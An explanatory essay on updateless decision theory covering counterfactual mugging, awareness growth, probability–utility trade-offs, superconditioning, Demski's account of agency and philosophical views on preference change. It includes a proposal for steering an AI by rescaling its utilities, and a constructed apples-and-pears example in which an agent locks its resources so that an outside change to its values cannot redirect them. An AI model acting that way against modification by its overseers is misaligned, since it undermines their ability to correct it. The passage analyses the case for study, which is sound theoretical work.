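Another LessWrong discussion gives the example of an AI whose utility function is the welfare of creatures in the world it comes from. It might come from Earth or from an alien world that has a million times as many such AIs. If the AIs follow a certain policy, S, those in the alien world get a utopia worth 1 and those on Earth get nothing. If they don't, those on Earth can build a utopia worth 10 and those in the alien world get nothing. Before the AI knows where it is, the expected utility of following S is about 1 and that of refusing is about 0.00001.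 An updateless AI on Earth will therefore follow S, which might kill everyone there.

One participant suggested letting the AI update on whatever clarifies what its utility function means, such as which planet it comes from, and remain updateless about the rest. Children do something similar when they absorb the values of the place where they grow up and don't serve the values they might have absorbed elsewhere.

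The updating is hard to confine in this way. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and $10 in another only if it expects the AI to take just one. On seeing the $1,000, the AI might conclude that the "Earth" it is supposed to care about is one where both boxes contain money, and take both. An AI that reasons like this would have found the boxes empty. The participant who made the suggestion also saw that the AI, before learning where it came from, would want its possible later selves to keep any deal that benefited both on average. Those selves might still bargain after learning where they are, so part of the question is how much bargaining to do in advance and how much to defer.

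Letting a version leave the coalition would save Earth in this example. But if the paperclip maker and the lollipop maker were two versions of one corrigible agent, it would also prevent their trade, because the one in the wrong world would always do better by leaving. The commenter gave no rule for when a version may leave. Without one, the coalition has the same weakness as the adviser whom a person can drop whenever she dislikes the advice.

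### Revising utilities as awareness grows

Independently of UDT, economists have studied how an agent's utilities should change when it becomes aware of more possibilities. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility to agents whose concepts change. An agent can fail to conceive of something altogether, like a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear plant on an island without thinking of tsunamis. Its concepts can also be too coarse, as when the planner thinks of a tsunami but not of the directions it might come from. Both can happen with outcomes as well as with states of the world.

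Dietrich shows that six axioms about preferences hold exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules when its awareness changes:

- the utilities of outcomes that the change doesn't affect may shift by a constant and stretch by a positive factor, but nothing else;
- the probabilities of unaffected events keep their ratios, much as in reverse Bayesianism;
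- enough probabilities never change at all, because they represent objective risk.

So if three unaffected outcomes had utilities of 0, 4 and 10, they might now have utilities of 2, 4 and 7, where each is half the old one plus 2. The middle outcome is still two fifths of the way from the worst to the best, so the agent ranks all gambles among the three outcomes as it did before.

Dietrich calls the revision of utilities "a genuine necessity" rather than a mere change of units, because in general no choice of units keeps them constant at every level of awareness. For example, suppose outcome a always has utility 0. When the agent conceives of a, b and c, it values c twice as much as b. When it conceives of a, b and d, it values d three times as much as b. When it conceives of a, c and d, it values d two and a half times as much as c, which would make d worth five times as much as b. Any two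 of these levels of awareness share only two outcomes, so the first rule holds, but no choice of units keeps the utilities the same at all three. If an agent only ever adds outcomes to those it already conceives of, however, one can always choose units so that the old outcomes keep their utilities.

Dietrich's first rule applies to the agent who planned on Monday to pay Omega and decided on Tuesday that giving in was as bad as losing $20,000. On Monday, the difference in value between paying and getting nothing was 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, of the difference between getting nothing and getting the prize. On Tuesday it was 20,100/10,000, or 201 per cent. If the agent had the same three outcomes in mind on both days, the rule forbids this change.

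But perhaps on Monday the agent thought only of "losing $100", and on Tuesday it began to distinguish losing it by giving in to a demand from losing it in some other way. Two finer outcomes have then replaced a coarse one, and the rule doesn't restrict how the agent values them. In a stricter version of the theory, which Dietrich calls classical, the coarse outcome's utility has to be a weighted average of the utilities of the finer ones. The three rules don't require this, and they allow the coarse outcome to have a higher utility than either finer one.

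The theory thus permits new values when an agent draws new distinctions, but not when it changes its mind about outcomes it already distinguished. Ngo's proposal is more permissive, because either kind of change might rate well under U′. Dietrich assumes, without argument, that a single agent has all these levels of awareness.

What the restriction rules out depends on which concepts we attribute to the agent on Monday. Dietrich takes the agent's concepts as given, so someone who wanted to excuse a change in values could always claim that Monday's concepts were too coarse. But there can be evidence about which concepts the agent had. Dietrich mentions asking the agent which outcomes it distinguishes and looking at which options its choices distinguish. If Monday's agent would already have paid extra to lose $100 in some way other than by giving in to a demand, it already distinguished the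 two kinds of loss before Tuesday.

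## Whether a change of probability differs from a change of utility

Dietrich gives separate rules for probabilities and utilities, treating a change in one as a different event from a change in the other. But an agent's choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so a change in one can often have the same effect on choices as a change in the other.

### How probabilities and utilities trade off

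Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let U(f, w) be the utility of following policy f in that world. An updateless agent ranks policies by

V(f) = Σ P(w) · U(f, w)

Now replace P with any other probabilities Q that are positive wherever P is, and multiply the utilities in each world by P(w)/Q(w). The value of a policy becomes

Σ Q(w) · [P(w)/Q(w)] · U(f, w) = Σ P(w) · U(f, w)

Q cancels out, so every policy keeps its old value and the ranking stays the same.

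For example, suppose the agent facing Omega raises its prior probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Old prior | Old payoff for paying | New prior | Rescaled payoff for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | +$10,000 | 0.9 | +$5,555.56 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | 0.1 | −$500 |

Paying is now worth 0.9 × 5,555.56 − 0.1 × 500 = $4,950, as before, and refusing is still worth nothing. The agent would make the same choices whether it thought the coin was fair and valued every dollar equally, or thought heads had a 90 per cent chance and valued a dollar on tails nine times as much as a dollar on heads.

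*Utility vs Probability* uses this trade-off to control an AI. The aim is to make the AI act as if some event X were more likely than it believes, without giving it a false belief, which might not be stable. Doubling the odds of X has the same effect on the AI's choices as doubling the utility of every outcome in which X occurs. A reader repeatedly asked for a case where the two methods would lead to different behaviour. The author didn't offer one, but worried that changing one probability means changing many related ones consistently, whereas a change of utility has "consistency built in". The reader replied that one can raise the probability of every world where X occurs by the same factor.

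### Conditioning as a change of utility

Once an agent conditions on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. Suppose that it instead keeps its old prior but stops caring about heads, so that everything that happens there has a utility of zero. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50, and refusing is again worth nothing. The ranking is the same. In general, for any event E,

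Σ P(w | E) · U(f, w) = (1/P(E)) · Σ P(w) · U(f, w), where the second sum covers only the worlds in E

and dividing every value by P(E) doesn't change their order. So conditioning on E ranks policies just as the old prior does with a utility function that ignores every world outside E.

An agent that updates on Omega's coin goes from caring about two worlds to caring about one, which Soto says is "not so different from our utility function changing".

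An updateful agent that sees tails behaves exactly as if it had stopped valuing anything that happens on heads. This is a problem for extending the replacement view to updateful agents, because that view says an agent is replaced when its values change but not when it gets new evidence. If new values make a new agent, it is hard to see why seeing tails doesn't, and the view then becomes the one in *You're Not One "You"*. A UDT agent avoids the problem because it doesn't condition its prior before ranking policies.

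Rescaling payoffs can't reverse the effect of conditioning, because once heads has a probability of zero, no payoff on heads, however large, adds to a policy's value.

### What the trade-off requires

A change of utility can be equivalent to a change of probability only if the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities. Suppose an agent doesn't care how a coin lands and gives every outcome a utility of 1. Doubling its utilities on heads gives it 2 on heads and 1 on tails, so it will weight the coin towards heads if it can. If its utilities had all been −1, the same doubling would have made it weight the coin towards tails, even though an agent with utilities of −1 everywhere has the same preferences as one with 1 everywhere. Raising the agent's probability of heads would have given it no reason to interfere with the coin.

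In UDT, the weights on world programs meet this condition, because the designer sets them in advance and a policy affects only how each program runs. The condition fails for M, the agent's estimates of how the programs would run, because those estimates depend on the policy.

The trade-off also requires that the same outcome can have different utilities in different worlds. In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine a unique prior only if we assume that its utility function is state-independent, which means, for example, that a dollar is worth the same however a coin lands. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, shows that this assumption is a convention. Savage's axioms don't imply it, and no choice within his framework can test it. Without it, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

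Karni also shows that watching an updateful agent learn doesn't reveal its probabilities. Suppose a witness to the toss makes a report that has probability 0.2 if the coin landed heads and 0.8 if it landed tails. An agent that started with even odds now gives heads a probability of 0.2, and a policy of paying is worth 0.2 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 100 = $1,920 to it. An agent that started at 0.9, with the rescaled payoffs, now gives heads about 0.69, and the same policy is worth about $3,692 to it. All the second agent's values are larger by the same factor, about 1.92, so the two agents still make the same choices.

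Karni avoids this problem by studying agents that can influence what happens, such as a person who diets to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also buys life insurance. The rescaling factor then differs between actions. If the range of possible observations is rich enough, how the person's preferences change with new information determines their prior. This method can't recover a prior for Omega's coin, because nothing the agent does affects the toss.

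Beliefs and values may still be different things. Karni allows that beliefs may be real psychological states, and gives an example in which mistaking them matters. An employer knows a worker's preferences but is wrong about the worker's prior. When new information arrives, the employer mispredicts the worker's new preferences and offers a contract with the wrong incentives. So there may be a fact about whether an agent changed its prior or its utility function, even when its choices in front of Omega fit both descriptions.

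UDT doesn't include Savage's convention. Its utility function ranks whole histories, so it can value the same sum of money differently in different worlds. This suits people who regard the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each world, but the trade-off between probability and utility doesn't depend on that interpretation.

### Changes of value that no change of prior can match

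A comment under *Utility vs Probability* points out that the trade-off is asymmetric, because no change of probability matches a change of utility that reverses a preference within a world. Suppose an agent comes to enjoy giving money to Omega, so that paying on tails is worth +$50 instead of −$100. If it knows the coin landed tails, it now prefers paying. An agent with the old payoffs would prefer refusing, whatever its prior, because weighting a loss by a probability can shrink it but can't turn it into a gain.

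The agent who decided on Tuesday that giving in to Omega was as bad as losing $20,000 is different. Paying on tails was already a loss, and the change only made it 201 times as large. An agent with the old payoffs would rank the two policies in the same way if it gave heads a probability of 1/202. Paying would then be worth

10,000/202 − 100 × 201/202 = −$50

so it would refuse too. In this game, acquiring a principle has the same effect as deciding that heads had been very unlikely.

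The two agents can differ in other choices. Suppose a friend offers a bet on the same toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails. The new principle concerns only money handed over on demand, so the agent with that principle values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = $2.50 and accepts. The agent with the new prior expects to lose about $4.93 and declines. Rescaling could make the two agents match again only by changing the value of all money on tails, which the principle does not do.

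Suppose someone thinks that an agent survives any change of prior but no change of utility function. If we can attribute the agent's new behaviour to either a new prior or new values, then on this view the agent survives under the first description but not the second. The behaviour alone can't settle which description is right, so anyone who holds this view needs a further reason to treat the two changes differently.

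One possible reason to treat the two changes differently is that evidence bears on beliefs but not on values. This reason applies better to everyday credences than to a prior, which an agent has before it sees the evidence. Demski also thinks that the standard for a correct prior has to include more than accuracy. Another possible rule is that an agent survives a change of utility unless the change reverses a preference within some world. This rule has a mathematical basis, but it fits poorly with what people care about, because the agent would survive learning to detest Omega's demand but not learning to enjoy it slightly.

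The replacement view avoids this difficulty because it holds that either change ends the agent. A view on which the agent survives both changes avoids it too. The trade-off is therefore a reason to treat the two changes alike, but not a reason to prefer one of these views to the other.

A reader of *Utility vs Probability* worried that people could use the trade-off politically, by describing those with different values as having false beliefs and then presenting the suppression of those values as correcting an error. The author replied that this would be hard, since turning someone who maximises a complex utility function into someone who minimises it would mean "redefining the entire universe". That reply covers people whose preferences are reversed, but not people who merely care more or less about something, as the agent with the new principle does.

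### Superconditioning

A change of probability can also look like learning. Suppose you glimpse Omega's coin in poor light, and your probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. You can't say exactly what you saw, so there is no proposition to condition on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought conditioning was too restrictive for uncertain observations like this one, and proposed a more general rule for changing probabilities.

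We can still represent the change as conditioning if we add an event E to the model, where E has probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails.

| | E | Not E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Tails | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The totals match your original probabilities. E has probability 0.5, so conditioning on it gives heads a probability of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. This technique, called superconditioning, comes from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell.

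Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates their theorem. A shift from probabilities P to probabilities P′ can be represented as conditioning in some larger space if and only if there is a number B ≥ 1 such that, for every possibility ω,

P′(ω) ≤ B · P(ω)

The condition is necessary because conditioning on E divides by the probability of E, so it can multiply a possibility's probability by at most 1 over the probability of E. Here E has probability 0.5, so B = 2 is enough. When there are finitely many possibilities, the theorem rules out only shifts that raise a possibility from zero to a positive probability. When there are infinitely many, a shift can violate the condition even if every possibility starts with a positive probability. For example, if the nth possibility goes from 2/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ, its probability grows by a factor of (3/2)ⁿ/2, which exceeds any fixed B for large enough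 n.

The coin example also connects superconditioning to the trade-off with utility. An agent that keeps its old prior can imitate the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 by multiplying its utilities by 1.8 on heads and by 0.2 on tails. Halving these factors gives 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of E given heads and given tails. The same 9 to 1 ratio between the two worlds can therefore describe a piece of evidence, a new prior or a change in how much the agent cares about each world.

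A shift can pass the test without being an instance of learning. The theorem would apply to the shift even if a hypnotist had caused it, and Huttegger grants that the added events may be "mere mathematical artifacts". But sometimes they might be real. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose probabilities seem to jump when its engineer looks at them, although the automaton is conditioning on propositions in its machine language. Something similar could happen below the level of a person's awareness.

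Huttegger proves a stricter result for all the probabilities an agent might end up with. These probabilities can come from conditioning on a set of mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of them. If the glimpse would have left you at either 0.9 or 0.1, equal weights give the prior of 0.5. If a drug would have left you at either 0.9 or 0.7, no weights give 0.5, although each shift would pass on its own. A pill that left you at 0.9 or 0.1 at random would pass even this stricter test without giving you any evidence about the coin.

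### Possibilities that start at zero

The agent who thinks of Nomega and decides that there had been a 40 per cent chance of meeting it fails even the easier test. If the old probability of Nomega was zero, B would have to satisfy 0.4 ≤ B × 0, which is impossible. Conditioning in the larger space can't make the probability positive, because every part of a zero-probability event also has probability zero. Rescaling utilities under the old prior fails too, because a payoff in a world with zero probability adds nothing to expected utility.

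Strictly, the agent had no probability for Nomega, and we supply the zero when we model its earlier state. We could supply 0.01 instead, and B = 40 would then be enough for Nomega. But we would be attributing to the agent an opinion about a being it had never thought of.

A zero in an agent's current credences is less serious than a zero in its prior. Suppose a witness convinces you that a coin landed tails, and then convinces you that it landed heads. You can't get from the first belief to the second by conditioning, because the first gives heads probability zero. But as Huttegger shows, both beliefs can come from the same prior by conditioning on different evidence. A UDT agent has kept that prior, so it doesn't have to revise anything when the evidence reverses.

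Huttegger suggests that a shift that can't be represented by superconditioning is, at least to a first approximation, unsupported by any learning and irrational. If this applied to awareness growth, Alice would be irrational to realise that some predictors are crazy. But the superconditioning theorem compares two sets of probabilities over the same possibilities, and Alice now considers more possibilities than before. Her shift isn't learning in the sense of conditioning, and whether it is reasonable depends on whether she has good principles for setting priors.

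For shifts that do pass, calling them learning or revision can change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent's probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.005. If it fell because of evidence, a UDT agent still ranks policies by its original prior, under which always paying Omega is worth $4,950. If the agent has revised its prior, paying is worth 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50, and it should refuse. Superconditioning can't distinguish the two cases, because the shift in probability is the same in both.

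The superconditioning test can't decide whether one agent has replaced another, either. If a change of prior passes the test, a defender of the replacement view could say that the agent always had a fixed prior over the larger space and has merely received an input. With finitely many possibilities, that would cover every change of prior except those that give probability to something that had none. A hypnotised person would then remain the same agent, while someone who thought of Nomega would become a new one. To avoid this result, the defender has to show that the larger prior really belonged to the agent, and the theorem proves only that such a prior can be constructed.

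## What makes earlier and later decision-makers one agent, and whether it affects what they do

Demski's *Coherent Care* describes an agent as a collection of related decisions with "a continuity of purpose". Comparing an agent's probabilities and utilities before and after a change can't show whether one agent has replaced another.

Demski takes the idea from living things. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An animal has many such useful features, and its parts don't usually work against one another. He infers that good advice should serve the purposes of whoever receives it, so it shouldn't set one of an agent's decisions against another.

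By this criterion, Monday's planner and Wednesday's refuser can be one agent even if their priors or utility functions differ, as long as their decisions serve a common purpose. The person before a coin toss and the person after it can also be one agent, contrary to *You're Not One "You"*.

### From single decisions to whole problems

Demski calls an agent's beliefs, values and available actions at a given moment a "decision-point". Causal and evidential decision theory each take one decision-point and recommend an action. A decision procedure assigns an action to every decision-point. For Demski, a decision problem is a process that applies a decision procedure at one or more decision-points and produces a world with a certain utility.

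Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. On tails, Omega asks for $100 and the procedure answers. On heads, Omega works out what the procedure would answer at that same decision-point, and pays $10,000 if the answer is "pay". We can now calculate any procedure's average payoff in this problem.

The comparison is fair only if the problem gives the procedure accurate beliefs. Demski considers two ways to define accuracy. One requires the agent's beliefs to match the true probabilities given what it observes, even if Omega is only imagining the observation. An updateful agent that sees tails is then certain of tails, and it refuses to pay. The other definition requires the agent to allow for the possibility that it exists only in Omega's imagination. Omega consults the agent once however the coin lands, so the agent should give even odds to being real and being imagined. Paying is then worth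 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and even an updateful agent pays, provided it cares about the money its real counterpart gets. (Demski suggests that superconditioning relates the two definitions.)

Demski prefers the definition based on observations because it seems to cover more problems. If we also judge procedures by their average performance, UDT performs best. But that scoring could be called circular, since it averages over both outcomes of the coin flip. Demski therefore needs a separate reason to judge the decisions together, and he intends the idea of a shared purpose to be that reason.

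UDT also needs a prior, which Demski's decision problems don't provide, so the decision procedure has to supply one. He suggests that each decision-point could instead include a prior alongside the agent's current beliefs, which would give a form of open-minded updatelessness. This would make it harder to defend the replacement view by equating an agent with its algorithm, because if the prior is an input, changing it doesn't change the algorithm.

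### The Pareto test

To make "shared purpose" precise, Demski first tries Pareto-optimality. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. He applies this test to the preferences at every decision-point in a problem. The agent's decisions are in conflict if another procedure would be better by the preferences at one decision-point and worse by none.

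Suppose that in the symmetric game, the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails each care only about the money in their own branch. Each gets nothing if both refuse and $9,900 if both pay, so refusing on both heads and tails fails the test.

However, the test does not settle the original counterfactual mugging, which is the disputed case. Suppose the agent decides once before the toss and again after seeing tails. Paying is worth $4,950 by its preferences before the toss and −$100 by its preferences afterwards, while refusing is worth $0 by both. Neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both pass the test.

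A missed Pareto improvement is good evidence of conflict, but passing the test is only weak evidence of a shared purpose. In chess, any result that is better for one player is worse for the other, so every result is Pareto-optimal even though the players are not one agent. A policy of paying only on heads in the symmetric game also passes, though it makes one branch lose $100 so that the other can gain $10,000. Demski thinks the test is a reasonable formalization but not the only one worth considering.

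### Uncertainty about what to care about

His other suggestion draws on *Geometric UDT*, his proposal for letting hypotheses bargain. It divides the possible worlds into groups according to what the agent might turn out to care about. Mathematicians call such a division a partition, and Demski uses this one to represent the agent's moral uncertainty. Within a group H, the value of a policy f is

V(f, H) = Σ P(w | H) · U(f, w), summing over the worlds w in H

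The agent must choose a policy that is Pareto-optimal across the groups, meaning no other policy has a higher value in one group without a lower value in another.

Under moral certainty, a single group contains every world, so V is expected utility by the prior and the agent follows ordinary UDT. At the other extreme, each world is its own group, so every fact is a moral fact, and Demski concludes that the agent is fully updateful. Such an agent may refuse Omega because it wants to do well in the actual world, and how the coin landed is part of what it was morally uncertain about. (*Coherent Care* at one point uses "updateful" for both extremes, but its conclusion makes clear that moral certainty goes with updateless behaviour.)

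With one group, paying Omega is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. With separate groups for heads and tails, paying is worth $10,000 to the heads group and −$100 to the tails group. Both policies are then Pareto-optimal, so the choice depends on the bargaining rule. Under this rule, the baseline is what an updateful agent would do, which is to refuse, and a deal must leave no group worse off than that. Paying would leave the tails group $100 worse off, so the agent refuses.

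In the symmetric game, however, Pareto-optimality rules out refusing on both heads and tails, even when they are separate groups. "Fully updateful" therefore can't mean that the agent ignores the other branch entirely.

Partitions between these extremes are more useful for a change of values. Take the agent who decided on Tuesday that giving in to Omega was as bad as losing $20,000. Suppose on Monday it was unsure whether giving in was wrong and expected to find out. The partition then has two groups of worlds, those where giving in is wrong and those where it isn't, and the coin may land either way in each.

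| Policy | Value if giving in isn't wrong | Value if giving in is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | −$5,050 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay unless it proves wrong | $4,950 | $0 |

The last policy is at least as good as the others in both groups, as long as each group's values concern only its own worlds. An agent that follows it is updateless about the coin, since it still pays after seeing tails, but updateful about ethics. When it refuses to pay on Wednesday, it is following Monday's policy. But if Monday's agent was certain that only money mattered, there was only one group and its policy was to pay, so refusing on Wednesday breaks that policy.

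According to Demski, the shared purpose lies in the question of what to care about. Decision-points can disagree about the answer, and so in effect have different utility functions, but still belong to one agent. This explains how a person can change their mind about ethics without becoming someone else. It also means that whether a later agent is the same as Monday's depends on what Monday's agent was unsure about, which may be as hard to establish as what it really valued.

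The bargaining rule doesn't yet single out the sensible policy in this example. It maximizes the product of the groups' gains over the updateful policy, which here is always to refuse. The group in which giving in is wrong can't gain anything, so the largest possible product is zero. Always refusing therefore scores the same as paying unless giving in proves wrong, even though the second policy would gain one group $4,950 at no cost to the other.

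Demski found the same defect where one hypothesis values exactly the opposite of another. Anything that helps one hurts the other, and a single such pair is enough to spoil the product. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvements exist. He suggests that the policy might then need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

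*Geometric UDT* also distinguishes the prior an agent holds, which Demski calls the "honest" prior, from the prior its behaviour fits, which he calls the "fair" prior. In one version of his puppies and rainbows example, utility under each hypothesis depends on both worlds. The honest prior gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and making rainbows everywhere is then best. If the puppy hypothesis instead had a probability of 10/19 (about 0.526), following the evidence would tie for best with making rainbows everywhere and making puppies everywhere, each worth about 94.7. An agent that follows the evidence therefore acts as if it had this slightly different prior, though it has changed neither its probabilities nor its utilities.

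Demski describes the account of agency in *Coherent Care* as "not completely worked out" and isn't certain of its details.

### How philosophers treat a person whose preferences change

Philosophers who discuss preference change outside UDT usually treat the person as one chooser throughout. Strohmaier and Messerli survey this work in *Preference Change* (2023) and call a preference fundamental if no other preference underlies or justifies it. If you learn that the lottery ticket in someone's left hand has won, you come to prefer that ticket, but only because you already wanted a winning one. By contrast, an outgoing person who receives a letter saying a loved one has died may stop wanting company. The letter contains information, but the change doesn't follow from any deeper preference. Strohmaier and Messerli say that the letter "changes who they are", yet they describe someone who keeps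 living the same life with new preferences.

Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people who follow changing fashions want social distinction throughout, and only their means of getting it change. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later gave them up. A defender of the replacement view similarly says that an agent who comes to reject Omega's demand had always cared about not giving in. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such cases can be modelled with stable preferences, but the assumptions needed may be just as ad hoc as a change of preference. They also point out that heroin affects the nervous system, where preferences are realised, so it would be surprising if it never changed a fundamental one.

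Their own model explains why the same experience changes one person and not another. Doyle and Paris both enrol to study medicine, which they prefer to physics. Both then see a patient die, and only Doyle switches to physics. In the model, an experience changes someone's preferences if its intensity exceeds the sum of their commitments to the preferences they would have to give up. If the intensity is 7, and Doyle's commitment is 5 while Paris's is 9, only Doyle changes. Someone can want something strongly without being committed to it, like a fickle lover who wants one person intensely and another two days later.

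The survey then discusses how to choose when you expect your preferences to change. In one example, Anne wants to keep travelling, but she thinks that if she had a child she would prefer to have settled down. Yoaav Isaacs would tell her to act on her present utilities, and so to travel. Edna Ullmann-Margalit would tell her to consider which preferences she would prefer to have, though those higher-order preferences might change too.

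Richard Pettigrew would have Anne take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose her past and future selves each value settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self values settling down at 1 and travelling at 2. Settling down is then worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, and travelling is worth 1.6. But if half of the future weight goes to another possible Anne, who values settling down at 5, settling down is worth 1.85 and becomes the better option.

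Pettigrew is the main exception to the usual picture of a single chooser. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he calls himself a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. His present self will eventually hand its decision-making power to "the next self that replaces me". This resembles the replacement view, but his practical conclusion is very different. He thinks he must give some weight to the values of later selves because his decisions affect them, and that he may owe something to earlier selves who made sacrifices for him.

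### Reasons for treating the person as one chooser

According to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, a person's unity as an agent is a practical necessity that comes with deliberating, and doesn't depend on "a deep metaphysical fact". When you decide which of your desires to act on, you have to identify with some principle for choosing among them, and identifying with it unifies you.

Korsgaard was responding to Derek Parfit, who held that personal identity consists in more particular psychological facts, and that questions about it sometimes have no definite answer. He thought this should affect how much reason you have to care about your future. Korsgaard's reply would allow someone to accept Parfit's metaphysics and still deliberate as a single agent. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail to separate Parfit's practical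 conclusions from his metaphysics. Even if Korsgaard is right, the need to act as one agent now doesn't obviously extend to a future self who will have different values in ten years.

Michael Bratman gives a reason that covers longer periods. People have limited time to think and face temptations, so they need plans that they don't constantly reconsider. Bratman argues that policies for governing oneself also help create the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time. Harry Frankfurt gives a similar role to caring about something, which involves a stable disposition to act and a concern for the future. Strohmaier and Messerli cite both to support their idea of commitment. Like Demski's account, these base unity on how decisions fit together, but they allow a person to abandon old plans for a good enough reason.

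Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, observe that behavioural welfare economists conventionally model a person as multiple selves, which leaves open which self's preferences should count. They propose to approach this problem through the nature of personal identity.

Whether earlier and later decision-makers count as one agent also affects what looks irrational. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains dynamic inconsistency as "having conflicting desires over time". Such conflict is a fault only if the desires belong to one agent, because two people with conflicting desires merely disagree.

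### A constructed example with apples and pears

This invented example separates the question of identity from the question of what happens. An agent values only apples. It has 10 units of resources, each of which can produce one apple or one pear. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will alter the agent so that it values only pears. Before then, it can spend 2 units to lock the other 8 into producing apples.

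| Circumstances | Value of not locking | Value of locking |
|---|---|---|
| The altered system still carries out the original policy | 10 apples | 8 apples |
| The altered system pursues pears | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 apples | 8 apples |
| The original values endorse the change | 10 units of valued fruit | At most 8 units |

Locking wastes 2 apples if the altered system will carry out the original policy, but gains 3 apples on average if it will pursue pears. In the last row, the original agent values a pear grown after the change as much as an apple grown without it, so it has no reason to lock up its resources or bind its successor to a plan for apples.

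The agent may be unsure whether the altered system will carry out the original policy. If the probability that it will is s, not locking is worth 5 + 5s apples, so locking is better when s is below 0.6. To estimate s, the agent would have to know how the altered system makes decisions, for example whether it consults a stored policy or calculates afresh from its new values. Demski and colleagues have results about when an updateless agent would choose to modify itself, but the agent can't use them to estimate s here, because the alteration comes from outside.

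Locking is also wasteful by the Pareto test. Suppose the agent leaves its resources unlocked on the understanding that, if altered, it will make 8 apples and 2 pears. The expected number of apples is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, more than the 8 from locking, and the altered system gets 2 pears instead of none. Both sides gain because no resources go into locking. But after the alteration the system could make 10 pears instead, so the agreement is worth making only if the system would keep it. The altered system is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already in town when it is time to pay the driver.

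### Which differences are verbal

Suppose two observers agree that the altered system will pursue pears and that the original agent cares only about apples, but one says the agent has changed its values and the other says a new agent has replaced it. Both should expect 5 apples without the lock and 8 with it, and so recommend locking the resources. If they instead agree that the system will carry out the original policy, both should recommend leaving the resources unlocked. In either case their disagreement is verbal, because UDT's utility function ranks whole histories and nothing in a history marks one of the systems as "me".

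How the altered system works determines what it will do, but whether the original values endorse the change depends on those values, and perhaps on how the change comes about. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values can change from within or through outside forces. The agent might welcome a taste for pears that it acquired by trying them, but not one that a stranger installed. A utility function over whole histories can represent this preference, again without settling whether the agent is still the same one.

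Identity does affect behaviour when an agent's own rules or values refer to it. Suppose the altered system follows the rule "carry out the plans that I made". If its designers defined "I" as whatever runs on the same hardware, the system makes apples, and the original agent can safely leave all 10 units unlocked. If they defined "I" as whatever has the same utility function, the system makes pears, so the original agent should buy the lock and ends up with 2 fewer apples than under the first definition.

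Many people are like this system. Someone may keep a promise because she was the one who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the intuition that I am justified in having special concern for a future person only if he will be me. A person who shares that intuition and accepts the replacement view may stop saving for retirement because she thinks somebody else will enjoy it.

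An agent can also care about its later selves without settling whether they are the same agent. Suppose the apple-valuing agent adopts Pettigrew's averaging, giving weight v to the values its later self would have after an alteration and 1 − v to its present values. It counts a pear for the later self as equal to an apple for its present self. If no alteration happens, only the apple values count. Not locking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10v = 5 + 5v, while locking is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8(1 − v) = 8 − 4v. The agent should leave its resources unlocked when v exceeds 1/3, whether it thinks of the pear-valuer as itself or as a successor to whom it owes something.

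## What the name "updateless" commits a theory to

Whether a changed agent still follows an updateless theory is a separate question from whether it is still the same agent. Whether it still follows the theory depends partly on what "updateless" means, which people have explained in several ways.

### Where the name came from

The theory is slightly older than its name. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai's August 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes what people later called UDT1 but doesn't use the term. *Towards a New Decision Theory* says only that the algorithm does no Bayesian updating (also called conditioning) "explicitly", and it even calls its urn example "Return of Bayes".

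In an early LessWrong discussion, one participant used "updateless decision theory" to mean choosing a whole strategy, a function from states of knowledge to actions. They considered this "rather vacuous" because it makes an agent consistent almost by definition and reveals little about how to choose the strategy.

Yudkowsky later gave a similar definition, in which updateless theories (he uses the plural) maximize over policies instead of updating the agent's beliefs on what it senses and then selecting an action. He adds that it is fair to test such a theory on any problem where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input. It is fair to test an updateful theory only on problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does given the inputs it actually gets. Counterfactual mugging is a fair test only for updateless theories, because when the coin lands heads, Omega's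 payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

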